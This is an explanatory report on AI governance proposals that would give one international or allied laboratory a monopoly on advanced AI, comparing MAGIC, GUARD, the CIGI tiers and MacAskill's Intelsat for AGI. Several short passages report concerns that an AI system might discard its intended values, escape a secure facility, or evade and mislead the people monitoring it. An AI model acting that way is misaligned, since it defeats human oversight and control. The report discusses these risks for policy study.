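# A single international laboratory as the only permitted route to advanced AI

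## What is proposed and where the idea came from

Several plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would reserve the most capable systems for one international laboratory, which states would fund and govern together. Companies and national governments could still build AI up to an agreed limit, but only the joint laboratory could lawfully build anything above it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described such a body as the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, with a global moratorium on everyone else. Proponents use various names for this kind of laboratory; here it is called an "exclusive laboratory".

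The proposal would permit only one developer of advanced AI, a joint international laboratory, and limit everyone else to AI tools. Without that limit, the laboratory would be one more competitor among several, and the limit without a laboratory would be a ban on advanced AI. Supporters want both because they expect rival developers, each afraid of losing, to skimp on safety, but they do not want humanity to give up very capable AI for good. Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship".

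### Basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work humans can do. The term has no agreed definition, as Hausenloy and colleagues concede, and writers disagree about how close current systems are to it. *Superintelligence*, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some authors also require it to outdo all of humanity working together.

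An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*. To train a model, developers start with more or less random weights, run huge quantities of data through the model, and adjust the weights slightly at each step until it performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it, so a single theft would end a laboratory's monopoly on advanced AI.

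*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has tended to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and the chips required are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, so lawmakers have found it convenient for setting legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

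*Advanced AI* here means AI above the limit in a given plan, and the limit differs between plans. *Tool AI* is AI built for bounded tasks under human direction, and private and national laboratories could still develop it. Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples.

### A shared laboratory, an inspectorate and a monopoly

People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of states fund together. The label blurs the difference between a shared laboratory and the only permitted one. Governments or companies could pool money, chips and researchers in a shared institute and still let other firms work alone. CERN works this way. It controls access to the world's largest collider, and the expense of building another deters rivals, but no law forbids it. Hausenloy and colleagues make the same point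 about ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, which they say is too costly and complex for any single nation to replicate.

High costs would not keep competitors out in this way for an AI laboratory, because several companies already have the chips and staff, so only law could make it exclusive. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore call for an immediate restriction on all advanced AI development outside their consortium, and they present this as going further than other international research institutions do.

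An inspectorate, by contrast, would leave the training of advanced models to companies and examine their data centres or test the results. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Hausenloy and colleagues think this approach is too weak because a system might quickly gain dangerous abilities during training, and an audit of the finished model would then come too late. This objection is strong against audits done after training, but weaker against an agency with staff inside the companies and the power to halt a training run.

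The exclusive laboratory would also need inspectors, to check that no company or government is secretly training a forbidden model. Hausenloy and colleagues compare that part of their plan to IAEA-style schemes. Both camps therefore depend on verification but disagree about how many developers should be working under it.

### David Wood's four options

A simple way to sort the rival positions comes from the futurist David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, who asked how many organisations in the world the law should allow to develop what could become superintelligence. Wood distinguished four answers:

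1. **Be careful with ASI.** Many organisations each pursue their own course, with far more attention to safety than at present.
2. **Restrict ASI.** Only one organisation may do work that could lead to superintelligence, which removes the race.
3. **Pause ASI.** Nobody may take certain specified steps towards superintelligence until it is clear how to make it safe. Other AI continues to improve.
4. **Pause all new AI.** Nobody may make any major improvement in AI capability until it is clear that such improvements will not slide into superintelligence.

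The exclusive laboratory belongs under "Restrict ASI". A ban with no exemptions is "Pause ASI", and a system of several supervised developers is a stricter form of "Be careful" that adds inspectors and legal powers. But sorting proposals by the number of developers leaves out who owns the developers. A body open to every state, a project run by a few allies and a company that has defeated its competitors would each be a single developer, and someone who welcomed one might well fear another.

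Wood saw a serious objection to every option. If many developers only promise to be careful, some will cut corners, and the careful ones will fall behind. The other three options all require more international cooperation than seems possible, for a period that seems implausibly long. They might also hold back AI that could help with cancer or climate change.

Wood's reply to the last two objections depends mainly on the leading powers sharing two beliefs: that there is no point in winning what Wood called "a suicide race", and that "passive" AI, roughly tool AI in this report's terms, can deliver most of the benefits they hope for. Governments would feel no urgency without the first belief, and they would soon backslide if they didn't hold the second. Both the United States and China would have to take part, and countries that gave up their own AI ambitions would receive a guaranteed share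 of the gains. Wood admitted that this reply does not work for "Pause all new AI", because freezing tools would remove the benefits meant to make restraint bearable.

For an exclusive laboratory, the most important choice is between restricting and pausing. The argument for restricting is that no pause can last, because chips and training methods improve, more groups become able to build superintelligence, and eventually a reckless one does. On that view, a carefully chosen team should build it first, under the scrutiny of the world's leading safety researchers.

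Wood made two objections. The first was that even a careful team with no competitors might lose control of the system it built, which might discard the values the team had tried to give it or escape from a supposedly secure facility. The second was that a pause might last longer than its critics expect. Narrow AI could improve the monitoring of developers, and the visible benefits of AI tools would weaken the motive to go further. Wider understanding of the danger would also make people less willing to build superintelligence and more willing to report those who tried.

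Wood therefore preferred to begin with "Pause ASI", and to move later to "Restrict ASI" if the science of predicting what new systems can do went well, or to "Pause all new AI" if it went badly. A single laboratory is a possible second stage in this plan, though the strongest advocates of such a laboratory want it immediately.

### From Hogarth's island to treaty proposals

The idea of placing a dangerous technology under one international owner goes back at least to the American plan of 1946 for atomic energy. The AI version took shape in 2023. That April the *Financial Times* published Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Hogarth had invested in more than fifty AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and described growing alarm at what the industry was doing. By then at least eight organisations were raising a combined $20 billion to pursue AGI. Two years earlier, Hogarth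 had surveyed the core laboratories and found fewer than a hundred people working on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values.

Hogarth looked for a precedent in biology. Governments strictly control "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and have at times halted it. They treat new drugs more leniently, approving them after clinical trials. Hogarth suggested regulating "God-like" AI like gain-of-function research and narrow, useful systems like new drugs.

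Hogarth described a thought experiment called "the Island", in which experts trying to build God-like AI would work inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would become illegal, and the facility's products could go on sale "off-island" only once they were provably safe. The later proposal also combines a single permitted facility with a ban on all other attempts. The safety condition would be very hard to meet, since Hogarth also wrote that alignment was essentially an unsolved problem.

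Hausenloy and colleagues, who cite Hogarth's essay, developed his island idea into a proposal for an institution with a treaty, member states and a numerical limit on the computation private developers could use. They suggested 10^24 FLOP, the figure Hogarth gave for the largest model of 2022, which would have held private developers at about the level they had reached the year before. Miotti and Wasil recommended the consortium again in *Taking control* (2023), as "the world's only artificial general intelligence project". Miotti went on to lead the campaign group ControlAI and was the lead author of its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*.

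*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and named three that reserve AI above some limit for a central international institution. The first is MAGIC. The second is Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would take over at 10^23 FLOP. The third is a joint laboratory proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who define the limit by a judgement of risk and give no number.

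Bilge and Cass-Beggs also set a higher limit for the laboratory itself. Bilge puts it at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would forbid work that carries "unacceptable" risk until adequate means of control exist. In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a series of papers on a different arrangement, a project run by a small group of leading states.

### The idea reaches the companies

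By 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were discussing versions of the idea. At Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause in the development of bigger models if every other major company agreed. "I think so," Hassabis replied, and described an old dream of "an international CERN equivalent for AI", in which the best minds in the world would take the final steps towards AGI together, with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

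Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright remarked that the answer was an easy one for Hassabis to give, because nobody expects all the competitors to agree soon.

Hassabis was describing collaboration and did not call for a law barring others from developing advanced AI. His formal proposal that July was much more modest. According to Huxiu's *Altman's Internal Speech Exposed* (2026), a Chinese-language article, he proposed a standards body modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulator. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

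In October, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told employees about three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely, as reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026). One was an international inspectorate like the IAEA. Another, which Altman called the "Demis plan", was for the main laboratories to merge or pool their output in a single body that would supply new models to the participating countries.

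The remaining path was the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One developer gets AI that can improve itself, grows overwhelmingly rich and uses its wealth to deprive all others of computing power, or, in Altman's phrase, to "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that train AI). The name is unfair to Yudkowsky. As Huxiu points out, in 2022 he used burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an act it would take to stop others from building dangerous AI, and explicitly did not recommend it.

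Altman preferred the inspectorate. The clearest account is Long Yue's *Altman Proposes Three "Endgame Paths" for AI* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the original report, which relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him as saying of the single dominant company, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." Long adds that Altman wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which path to promote. Altman also conceded that both the inspectorate and the merger would take large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not risk giving ground to competitors in the meantime.

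These are second-hand reports of a private meeting, but Altman's public statements are consistent with them. In May 2023 he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority like the IAEA. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Speaking to the UN Security Council that September, Altman called for global standards, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

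None of Altman's three paths is an exclusive laboratory. The merger comes closest, but as reported it would combine the current leaders without banning new developers. OpenAI's latest position is further from the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Any company that met the conditions could pass a limit under their proposal, whereas advocates of an exclusive laboratory would allow only one developer to proceed.

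## The case for one exclusive laboratory

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues began their case for MAGIC with the objection that audits of finished models come too late. Governments do not wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before regulating it, and they want the same foresight for AI. They want training to be monitored constantly, with the means to abort a run that shows signs of dangerous capability. They conclude that advanced AI development must move into one central facility and stop everywhere else.

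Inspectors inside the companies could also halt a training run, so timing alone does not require a single site. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves accept that MAGIC might become a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

Hausenloy and colleagues justify the monopoly better in their remarks on competition. Designing a system so that people can understand it and limit what it does takes effort and usually makes it less capable, a disadvantage known as the "safety tax". Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more compute makes it more capable and easier to sell. Competing companies will therefore tend to favour unsafe systems, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that none of the safer designs they mention could compete with an ordinary model given more compute. A developer without rivals could accept the disadvantage. Inspectors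 might instead require every company to use safer designs, but they would have to know which designs were safe enough, and the companies would have a strong incentive to argue for the cheapest.

### How MAGIC would work

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. To make it exclusive, member states would outlaw training runs above a set amount of compute everywhere else. Cloud-computing companies, which rent data centres to AI developers, would have to block larger runs, and states would check one another's enforcement. Cloud companies already record the size of their customers' jobs, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect no need for new monitoring at home. That holds only for developers who rent, since no cloud company can block a run in a data centre that the developer, whether a company or an army, owns. For the longer term, the proposal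 also includes a directory of AI chips, and export controls against states that stay outside or break the rules.

All this depends on compute remaining a good guide to capability, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that it may not. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. The proposed remedy is to lower the limit over time, but each reduction would extend the ban to smaller and more common installations, which are harder to find. Enforcement might then rely less on tracking machines and more on tracking people. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists, as one possible measure, tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers to make sure they have not joined a secret project.

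Inside the laboratory, safety would take priority over speed. Researchers would start from the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant models like GPT-4. They would look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known bounds, rather than automatically training a bigger model as companies do. They would add capability slowly, and only after they had a system that matched existing models and was provably safe. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

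Hausenloy and colleagues want this change of method because nobody understands the internal computations of today's models, and some abilities were discovered only after millions of people had begun using the models. One alternative they mention, "cognitive emulation", would mimic human-like reasoning in the hope of making the system's limits predictable. Another, the "open agency" model, separates the part of a system that represents the world from the parts that plan and act. They admit there is little evidence that such designs work. They also point to humans as proof that human-level minds can exist without wiping out humanity. This is weak support, since nobody can copy a person a million times or run one at many times normal speed.

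The stopping rule is the most attractive but least finished part of the design. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what would count as proof of safety or who would judge it. Under a strict standard, the laboratory might stay at the level of existing models for decades, which would make MAGIC hard to distinguish from a ban. If the standard were loose, researchers whose careers depended on progress might persuade themselves that it was time to go on.

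MAGIC would be among the most secure facilities on Earth, and its secrecy would make the proof harder to reach. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising safety research and restricting its publication could slow it down, since many groups trying different approaches would probably learn faster. This is a serious drawback for a laboratory that is allowed to advance only as fast as safety research does. But publishing safety research can also be dangerous. If researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller black box, which would be easier to constrain, anyone who applied the method to the largest models could make them far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

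The laboratory's first products would be scientific results. Hausenloy and colleagues have in mind successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and narrow systems aimed at problems such as cancer and ageing. The laboratory would check each result for danger before releasing it. Work on powerful general-purpose systems would follow only once narrow systems had automated research in their own fields, and only if the laboratory's systems seemed safe enough. Member states would therefore benefit early, at relatively low risk. But narrow AI would remain legal outside the laboratory, and Google DeepMind built AlphaFold without any treaty. The early results would attract members only if the laboratory could produce better ones than companies do, or share them more freely.

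To make MAGIC collective, powerful states such as the United States and China might sponsor it with an initial coalition and promise early and credibly that every other nation could take part. Each new member would strengthen the moratorium by closing its territory to rival projects. But wide participation in the research would make secrets harder to keep, so Hausenloy and colleagues suggest broad participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced research. They would choose researchers for their expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and represent as many nations as possible. Many members would then give up their own advanced AI in return for greater safety and a share of the benefits, but would have no access to the laboratory's internal research.

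Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether states would accept such a bargain, or what laws a ban would need. They only sketch a route in which the United States and a few other countries with authority over most advanced AI development impose moratoria at home, which become the basis for a treaty and then for MAGIC. As a precedent they cite the Montreal Protocol, under which the world gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had a safer substitute, but safe advanced AI has yet to be invented.

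Unleaded petrol, which Hausenloy and colleagues mention in a footnote, is a closer parallel. It was less competitive than leaded petrol at first, but overtook it after governments restricted leaded petrol and engineers improved unleaded. The safety tax might similarly shrink once the law banned the unsafe alternative. However, neither precedent required states to give up something they saw as a source of military power. Hausenloy and colleagues present MAGIC as one possible solution, and think an auditing body could work alongside it.

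### GUARD and the twenty-year ban

A year later, Miotti and co-authors proposed a larger plan, *A Narrow Path*, in which a joint laboratory has a smaller part. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* summarises the plan as combining immediate national measures with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called it a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish.

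The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries pass laws and set up institutions that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1, "Stability", they create international institutions so that these controls survive geopolitical rivalry and violations by states or private groups. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is for developing the science that would let people build and control "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy.

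The laboratory, called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), is one of the Phase 1 institutions. States would pool their resources and expertise there to research safe AI, and the plan would ban competitors. GUARD is meant to do safety research that rivals might neglect and to give states a reason to keep to the treaty, since they would share in work they had given up the right to do alone.

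GUARD's main limit is Phase 0's twenty-year legal prohibition on superintelligence, which binds GUARD as well as everyone else. MAGIC has no such ceiling or fixed waiting period, so it could keep adding capability as long as it could show each system to be safe. If a breakthrough in safety came after five years, MAGIC could move ahead, while GUARD would still have to wait. The fixed term means giving up some benefits if safety turns out to be easy, but it protects against a laboratory that declares success too early.

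*A Narrow Path* also goes into the national rules that the MAGIC proposal leaves out. On the blog dw2, Wood lists the headlines of Phase 0:

- a prohibition on AI that can break out of its environment;
- a prohibition on AI that improves other AI at machine speed;
- a requirement that developers have a valid safety justification before they deploy a system;
- limits on the general intelligence of AI systems, with separate licences for training, compute and applications;
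- monitoring and enforcement.

Several of these rules concern what a system can do or how developers use it, so they would still apply if a model became dangerous with little compute. They would also be harder to enforce than limits on compute. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but an inspector checking whether one AI is improving another has to understand the work being done there. The rule against self-improvement is broad, although it applies only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand. It exempts most ordinary software but covers chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose weights are produced by optimisation.

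In Wood's scheme, Phase 0 is an example of "Pause ASI", and Wood knew of no better starting point. But on dw2 Wood warned that changes outside the listed prohibitions might unexpectedly give a system dangerous abilities, because nobody understands well how new abilities emerge or how far current AI is from human-level reasoning. Wood also warned that new systems might evade or mislead the people monitoring them. Wood therefore wanted urgent work on another part of the plan, a "science of intelligence" with its own methods of measurement, so that researchers could predict what a system can do before they switch it on. MAGIC needs the same science, because without it neither laboratory could tell how large a step its next system was.

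### The CIGI tiers

In both plans, the law treats the laboratory differently from everyone else. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, makes the laboratory one level in a graduated system. It borrows the legal form of the UN climate convention, in which states first agree on aims and principles and then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. The first protocol would cover AI that could cause a global catastrophe and would sort systems into four tiers.

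| Tier | Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common international restrictions; governments may regulate as they like |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only the international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |

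Cass-Beggs and colleagues label tier three "tolerable" but elsewhere describe it as very high-risk AI. They reserve it for the laboratory to prevent races in which companies or countries cut corners on safety. A monopoly prevents such races but leaves any danger that would remain even if a careful developer had unlimited time. Tier four covers systems for which that remaining danger is too great, and its restrictions apply to the laboratory too.

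The protocol also specifies who decides whether the laboratory may proceed with a system, which the MAGIC proposal left open. A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of system, and a political council would set the thresholds between tiers. For any system above the limit for licensed developers, the laboratory would need authorisation from the council, which would act on the recommendation of a separate agency that sets standards and monitors compliance. The potential global benefits would also have to justify the risk. A fifth body would settle disputes between states.

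Cass-Beggs and colleagues hope the tiers will focus political debate on how much risk society should accept, and leave scientists to estimate how much risk a given system carries. They compare this with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that figure from known designs and long experience. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for advanced AI are still at an early stage. They recommend producing a range of estimates where scientists disagree, and regulating by the most cautious ones. Estimates for an unfamiliar system might well vary widely. If they did, this rule would put most new systems in tier four and leave the laboratory with little it was allowed to build.

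The laboratory's role would depend on how the technology developed. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect that few models, if any, would have to stay in the laboratory, because licensed companies could safely build nearly everything. If AI advanced quickly and nobody had found a reliable way to control it, many of the most advanced systems would move into the laboratory, which would not train the most powerful ones itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the institutions in place before anyone knows how AI will develop, because a breakthrough could shift systems between tiers in either direction. A laboratory whose role can grow or shrink is easier to defend than one that must lead the world from the day it opens, though governments may be reluctant to pay for an expensive institution that might be underused.

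Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would require an arguably unprecedented degree of cooperation, and that many of the technologies for detecting how the world uses its computing power were not ready. They also had no settled way to persuade states to join institutions that would limit their own AI. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 as grounds for hope. In it, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union recognized significant risks from AI and called for collaboration, but the declaration did not commit any government to giving up AI projects. They also ask whether anyone can obtain the necessary assurance that an unprecedented technology is safe. If nobody can, tier four would stay closed indefinitely, and MAGIC could never develop anything more advanced than existing models.

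## The case for a project run by a few leading states

The plans for MAGIC, GUARD and the CIGI tiers all aim for membership open to the whole world. Some writers who also want a monopoly on advanced AI think a universal body is unachievable, and would give the monopoly to a small group of states that already have the companies, chips and researchers. The most detailed plan of this kind is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

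The main argument for a small group is that the United States would not accept anything broader. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, points out that global democratic control would require the United States to give up a lot of power. Campaigning hard for such control might make any joint project less likely and leave the American government to build AGI alone.

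MacAskill and Hadshar also think that a universal body would add less than it seems to. Replacing a single ruler with a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million. Extending the coalition from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. They add that wider membership might favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

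The first of these calculations counts the people whose governments would belong to the coalition, but it does not show how the coalition would treat everyone else when their interests conflicted with its own. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, MacAskill concedes that the membership underrepresents most of the world's population, and defends it as perhaps the best arrangement the United States would agree to.

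### How Intelsat for AGI would work

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry, which gives them some power over who can build AGI. MacAskill expects American campaigners to prompt the first talks. Meanwhile, a few other democracies would form a coalition to bargain with Washington. Once the founders had agreed, they would invite other countries and very large companies to invest and join.

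Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. The plan's summary describes a ban on all such runs, but the draft treaty in its appendix allows exceptions. A member could permit a training run above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved it and could verify that the model would not gain the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. The initial threshold is a thousand times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC, so private developers would keep far more freedom.

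The exception reflects what MacAskill fears most. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of systems can help to build the next, and progress might become extremely fast (an "intelligence explosion"). In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill therefore proposes a narrower monopoly than most plans do. It would cover large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic abilities such as engineering pathogens. Intelsat for AGI would thus reserve the route to superintelligence for itself, while supervised companies could go on training large frontier models in other fields, such as forecasting, policy analysis or medicine.

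The project would contract development to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than build its own laboratory. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with technical safeguards to stop the host government from seizing control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the rest. The American government would have enough votes to settle most matters by itself, but would need support from other members on major ones, such as which company gets the contract, what values the AI should follow and when to release a model.

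The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this drawback because a large lead would let the project slow down or stop at the most dangerous stage, when even a pause of a few months might be very valuable. By then AI systems could do much of the safety research, so a month of delay would allow more safety work than a month would today. His plan, in which a small monopoly moves fast early and slows down later, is almost the reverse of MAGIC, which would begin from existing models and add capability only after a proof of safety. His plan also requires the members to slow down when they are closest to AGI.

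A country outside the project could still be "in good standing" if it showed verifiably that it had not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and if it had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it would get access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in products made with AI, a modest share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade. The arrangement would be provisional, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

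### MacAskill's comparison with the alternatives

MacAskill judges the plan against three other ways in which AGI might arrive.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits any one country's power and so the risk of dictatorship; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; possibly a larger lead, which allows more caution | More bureaucracy, which could mean falling behind or making dangerous mistakes; more participants from whom secrets could leak |
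| Regulated private companies | More likely to produce a monopoly, which would reduce racing; probably better security | Greater concentration of power and risk of abuse; less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to achieve; gives less away to authoritarian states; less risk that a deadlocked Security Council would paralyse it | Weaker legitimacy; a smaller chance that China takes part, and so a greater danger of a race or a conflict |

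The case for including allies rather than running a purely American project is fairly strong. Both would concentrate development, but allies would at least give the dominant government someone to answer to. It is harder to judge whether a joint project would be better than regulated companies. A monopoly reduces racing but also removes rivals who might check an abuse, and which effect matters more depends on how dangerous the race is.

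MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project. His main doubts are how unusual such a regime would be, the risk of poor decisions and bureaucracy, and the concentration of power. In footnotes to the Forethought newsletter, he says he has grown more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for commercial reasons, since customers want systems that do as they are told. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. If the explosion were mild, the leading developer would be less likely to leave everyone else far behind, and if companies had good reasons to solve alignment anyway, competition between them would be less dangerous.

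MacAskill calls the specifics of his plan "almost certainly off-base" and does not intend to pursue this line of research. He published it so that governments would have a worked-out design ready if political opinion suddenly changed.

### Why the United States and others might join

A country that leads in AI would need good reasons to give others a say, and MacAskill suggests both rewards and threats. Allies could share the cost. On current trends, he estimates, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help build AGI if doing so did not leave the United States wholly dominant, and some American researchers might be more willing to work on a government project for the same reason. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could also increase production of chips and equipment and promise the project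 first access, or even agree to sell the most advanced chips only to the project.

The same countries could threaten to withhold what they supply. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands could block their sale to American firms or offer them to China. Governments could bar their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI or, in the extreme, threaten cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. They could also build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI", as European governments created Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners.

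*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives some support to the threat of a rival project. It argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies with a stake in AI, could feasibly produce frontier models. But it estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, so the partnership would start far behind. Its members' strongest leverage is their place in the supply chain for new chips, but using it would be risky because Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence.

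MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the plan asks little of the United States, which would still control most of what happened. That makes American consent more likely, but it also reduces what the other founders would gain. They would join mainly because they fear the United States building AGI alone. In that case they would have no control over AGI and little claim on its benefits, and at worst they might lose all power over their own future, so even a limited vote on major decisions would be worth having.

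American leaders' view of the offer would depend on what they believed about AI. If they expected AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost would be the main attraction. If they expected an intelligence explosion, they might accept much larger sacrifices, and foreign governments might make far more serious threats. MacAskill's examples of such an explosion are algorithms becoming a hundred thousand times more efficient within a year and an economy that doubles in size every year. He thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect an explosion, but that they are more likely to hold something close to the first view.

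### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a similar group of states with even more American control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" among the American government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. Taiwan would be a partner from the start. The partnership would be modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which the United States leads, a private contractor does most of the work, and allies get access and contracts according to what they pay. Belfield notes that that programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

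The allies would probably have no formal vote. Belfield considered the voting systems of several international bodies and concluded that all of them risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. More likely, the United States would consult its partners and then decide, and the chip clusters would be on American soil under American security. The allies' influence would come from being able to object or leave. MacAskill's plan gives them somewhat more power, since the United States could not take the most important decisions without them.

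Belfield's partnership would begin as one developer among several. It would train a frontier model as a pilot project, then build larger computing clusters if the pilot succeeded. It would absorb the remaining private and national projects in the participating countries only later, and Belfield expressly rejects using a ban to do this. Manufacturers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a time, and supply them to licensed companies once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. The partnership could therefore become the only frontier developer in practice without having a legal monopoly. A company with old chips could still legally try to catch up by finding better algorithms.

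Belfield compares an allied partnership with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. He ranks the national project higher on security, and both alternatives higher on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, but they are a problem for anyone who prefers a small group because it is practical. An allied project is easier to create than a universal one, but harder than a private or national one.

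### OpenSeek, a joint American and Chinese laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Lawfare, 2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, would limit the project to the two main rivals, the United States and China. It proposed merging a leading laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one nicknamed "OpenSeek". Belfield had called a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage and the military value of frontier AI.

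Goldstein and Salib argue that a country falling behind in an AI race would have a strong reason to attack before the race ended, because the loser might face an opponent with unassailable military power. Agreeing to stop would have drawbacks too. A government that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines, scientific discoveries and wealth. Unlike with missiles, though, the leader can copy a finished AI model for its rival at almost no cost. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

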